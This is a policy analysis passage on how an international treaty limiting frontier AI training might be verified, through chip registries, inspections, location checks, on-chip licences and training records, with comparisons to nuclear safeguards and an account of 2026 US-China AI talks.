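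Research would be hard to police, partly because governments would find new ideas much harder to detect than new data centres. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that they could be tracked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. That estimate leaves out AI agents, some of which have already set records in small training contests.

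### What would states have to check?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. For computing that a state declares, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run described, and that it has the properties the rules require. They must also look for undeclared computing, which could run secretly at a known data centre, at a hidden one, or across many small groups of chips working together.

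The working paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while MIRI's treaty would have to detect much smaller ones. At the speed per chip achieved in training Apertus, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. They would draw little more than a megawatt, far less than the frontier-scale clusters that satellite images and electricity records can reveal. A low threshold prohibits more training, but compliance is much harder to verify.

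### Verification tools that exist and tools still on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings come from published research, not from tests of the devices.

| Method | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Customs data that show trade routes | A shared record of each chip from factory to destruction |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres | Dependable ways to catch a determined deceiver |
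| Location checks | Secure hardware on some chips | A network of trusted servers and strong protection against tampering |
| Built-in licences | Chips that can prove which software they started with | Chips that reliably stop without permission |
| Records of computation | Cloud billing data and counters on chips | Counters that owners cannot alter, and proof covering a whole run |

A registry would be fairly easy to start for new chips, because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the more advanced kinds in 2023. Registering chips already sold would be harder. Nobody has a reliable count of those smuggled into China, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total.

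Inspectors can count the chips in a building with existing technology, but they learn much less from a visit about what those chips did last month. The most demanding proposals add surprise visits, continuous monitoring and taking sample chips apart, but the people who designed these proposals say that these measures aren't yet feasible. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers measured this on ordinary jobs, not disguised ones.

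Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a correct answer within that time proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. One study estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner could defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and using it elsewhere. Even without such tampering, the check shows only where the chip is, though that would help to catch smugglers.

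A chip with a built-in licence could do only a set amount of computation before a regulator had to renew its allowance with a coded message. Without renewal, the chip would stop or slow to about 1 per cent of its normal speed. One design spreads thousands of small locks across each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its circuitry. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but its customers have much less reason to break the lock than a government at odds with others would. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories, so some designs require several governments to approve each renewal.

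Records of computation would let inspectors check how a model was trained. In one method, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and logs which text it used at each step. Inspectors pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same weights. Open-1B, the model designed for exact reproduction, is evidence that this can work if the developer accepts slower training. But a dishonest developer might prepare false data that pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

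Devices outside the chips could help monitor those already installed. A tap on the cables between chips would record the data they exchange, and a power meter would show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. Neither device is ready for this use. Employees and spies can provide information today, but nobody knows how often a state could stop its people from talking.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually combine six kinds of evidence, any one of which might be enough when fully developed. But they say people could probably get around the technical kinds until research improves them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If the compute needed for an ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will have fallen more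 than 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time this estimate allows. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors, customs records, informants and intelligence agencies, much as arms control did during the Cold War.

### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of agreements to restrict training often compare chips to uranium. Both are physical goods that must be produced, shipped and stored, and the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium, which many countries mine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors compare records with the material they find and use cameras, satellite images and dust samples to look for anything undeclared.

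Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which would complicate an agreement because China claims Taiwan and most governments do not recognise it. Taiwan already allows IAEA nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The countries that control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines would have to cooperate too. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, is listed as a signatory, and the declaration aims to secure supplies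 rather than limit training.

The comparison works less well for civilian use. In ordinary reactor fuel, less than 5 per cent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb usually needs around 90 per cent, so an inspector can measure how close a stock is to being usable in a weapon. Inspectors can't make a similar measurement on chips, because the same H100 can run a permitted model for customers and train a forbidden one later that day. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a developer can delete the logs of a training run.

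The physical requirements for a nuclear bomb stay roughly constant, while the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that it cannot rule out a weapon. The weights from one illegal training run could also be copied and spread worldwide, which is impossible with a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is considered a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but people who fear superintelligence would not accept even one failure of a training agreement.

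Chips are easier to control than enriched uranium in one respect, because they wear out and newer ones overtake them, while uranium stays usable almost indefinitely. If states agreed to stop making AI chips, a hidden stock would lose some of its value each year. Without such a halt, the comparison with uranium supports inspecting chip factories and the largest data centres, but it gives little reason to expect that inspectors could, for decades, prevent anyone from training a model with a given ability.

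### Would control of computing be realistic, or safe?

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a government dislikes. He said attempts to do so produce machines that work against their owners. The US government had tried something similar with telephones in 1993, when it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls while keeping a spare key for investigators. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass this access, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

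Supporters of an agreement can reply that they want to control only large clusters. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and inspectors at a data centre don't need to know what runs on anyone's laptop. This is a good reply as long as training a dangerous model takes a large cluster. MIRI's plan would restrict research to try to keep that true, which responds to people who call control unrealistic but gives people who fear for liberty another reason to object.

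The draft would let officials read training data, track researchers and decide which techniques people may use. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts publication of some nuclear research.

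That reply depends on expecting superintelligence soon. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to avoid an uncertain danger. China's veto is another problem, because it would let an authoritarian government block research in democracies. American courts might also reject a research ban on free-speech grounds before China could use its veto.

Baker and colleagues propose narrower safeguards, under which inspectors would leave small projects alone, check claims without revealing the data, and need several parties' approval before enforcing anything. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres under those conditions seems compatible with a free society, much as inspecting chemical plants is. A list of forbidden ideas in machine learning would be much harder to defend, and would probably drive some of the best researchers to countries outside the agreement.

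### Calls to slow down

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more limited proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators may find problems, but their presence doesn't oblige a company to train more slowly, and neither company has promised to slow down alone.

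Some politicians want to go further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both wanted regulations. He may see a deal between two leaders as different from global rules.

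Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Trump's position makes that unlikely for now, so talks between the United States and China are the most promising route to an agreement.

### What the talks with China have produced

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned a round of talks for November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives China's account). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to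 non-state groups.

In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue was under way. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But by late November, neither government seems to have announced that the planned round had taken place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement. China's published account says only that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human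 control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

None of these understandings limits how much either country may train. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and China objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a defence has little reason to accept a limit on training that would let its rival catch up.

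Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The incident channel could still lead to a broader agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. MIRI doesn't expect states to accept its full treaty at once, so its plan also starts with transparency and confidence-building. Sharing incident reports would give American and Chinese officials practice in exchanging sensitive information, but checking a training limit would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
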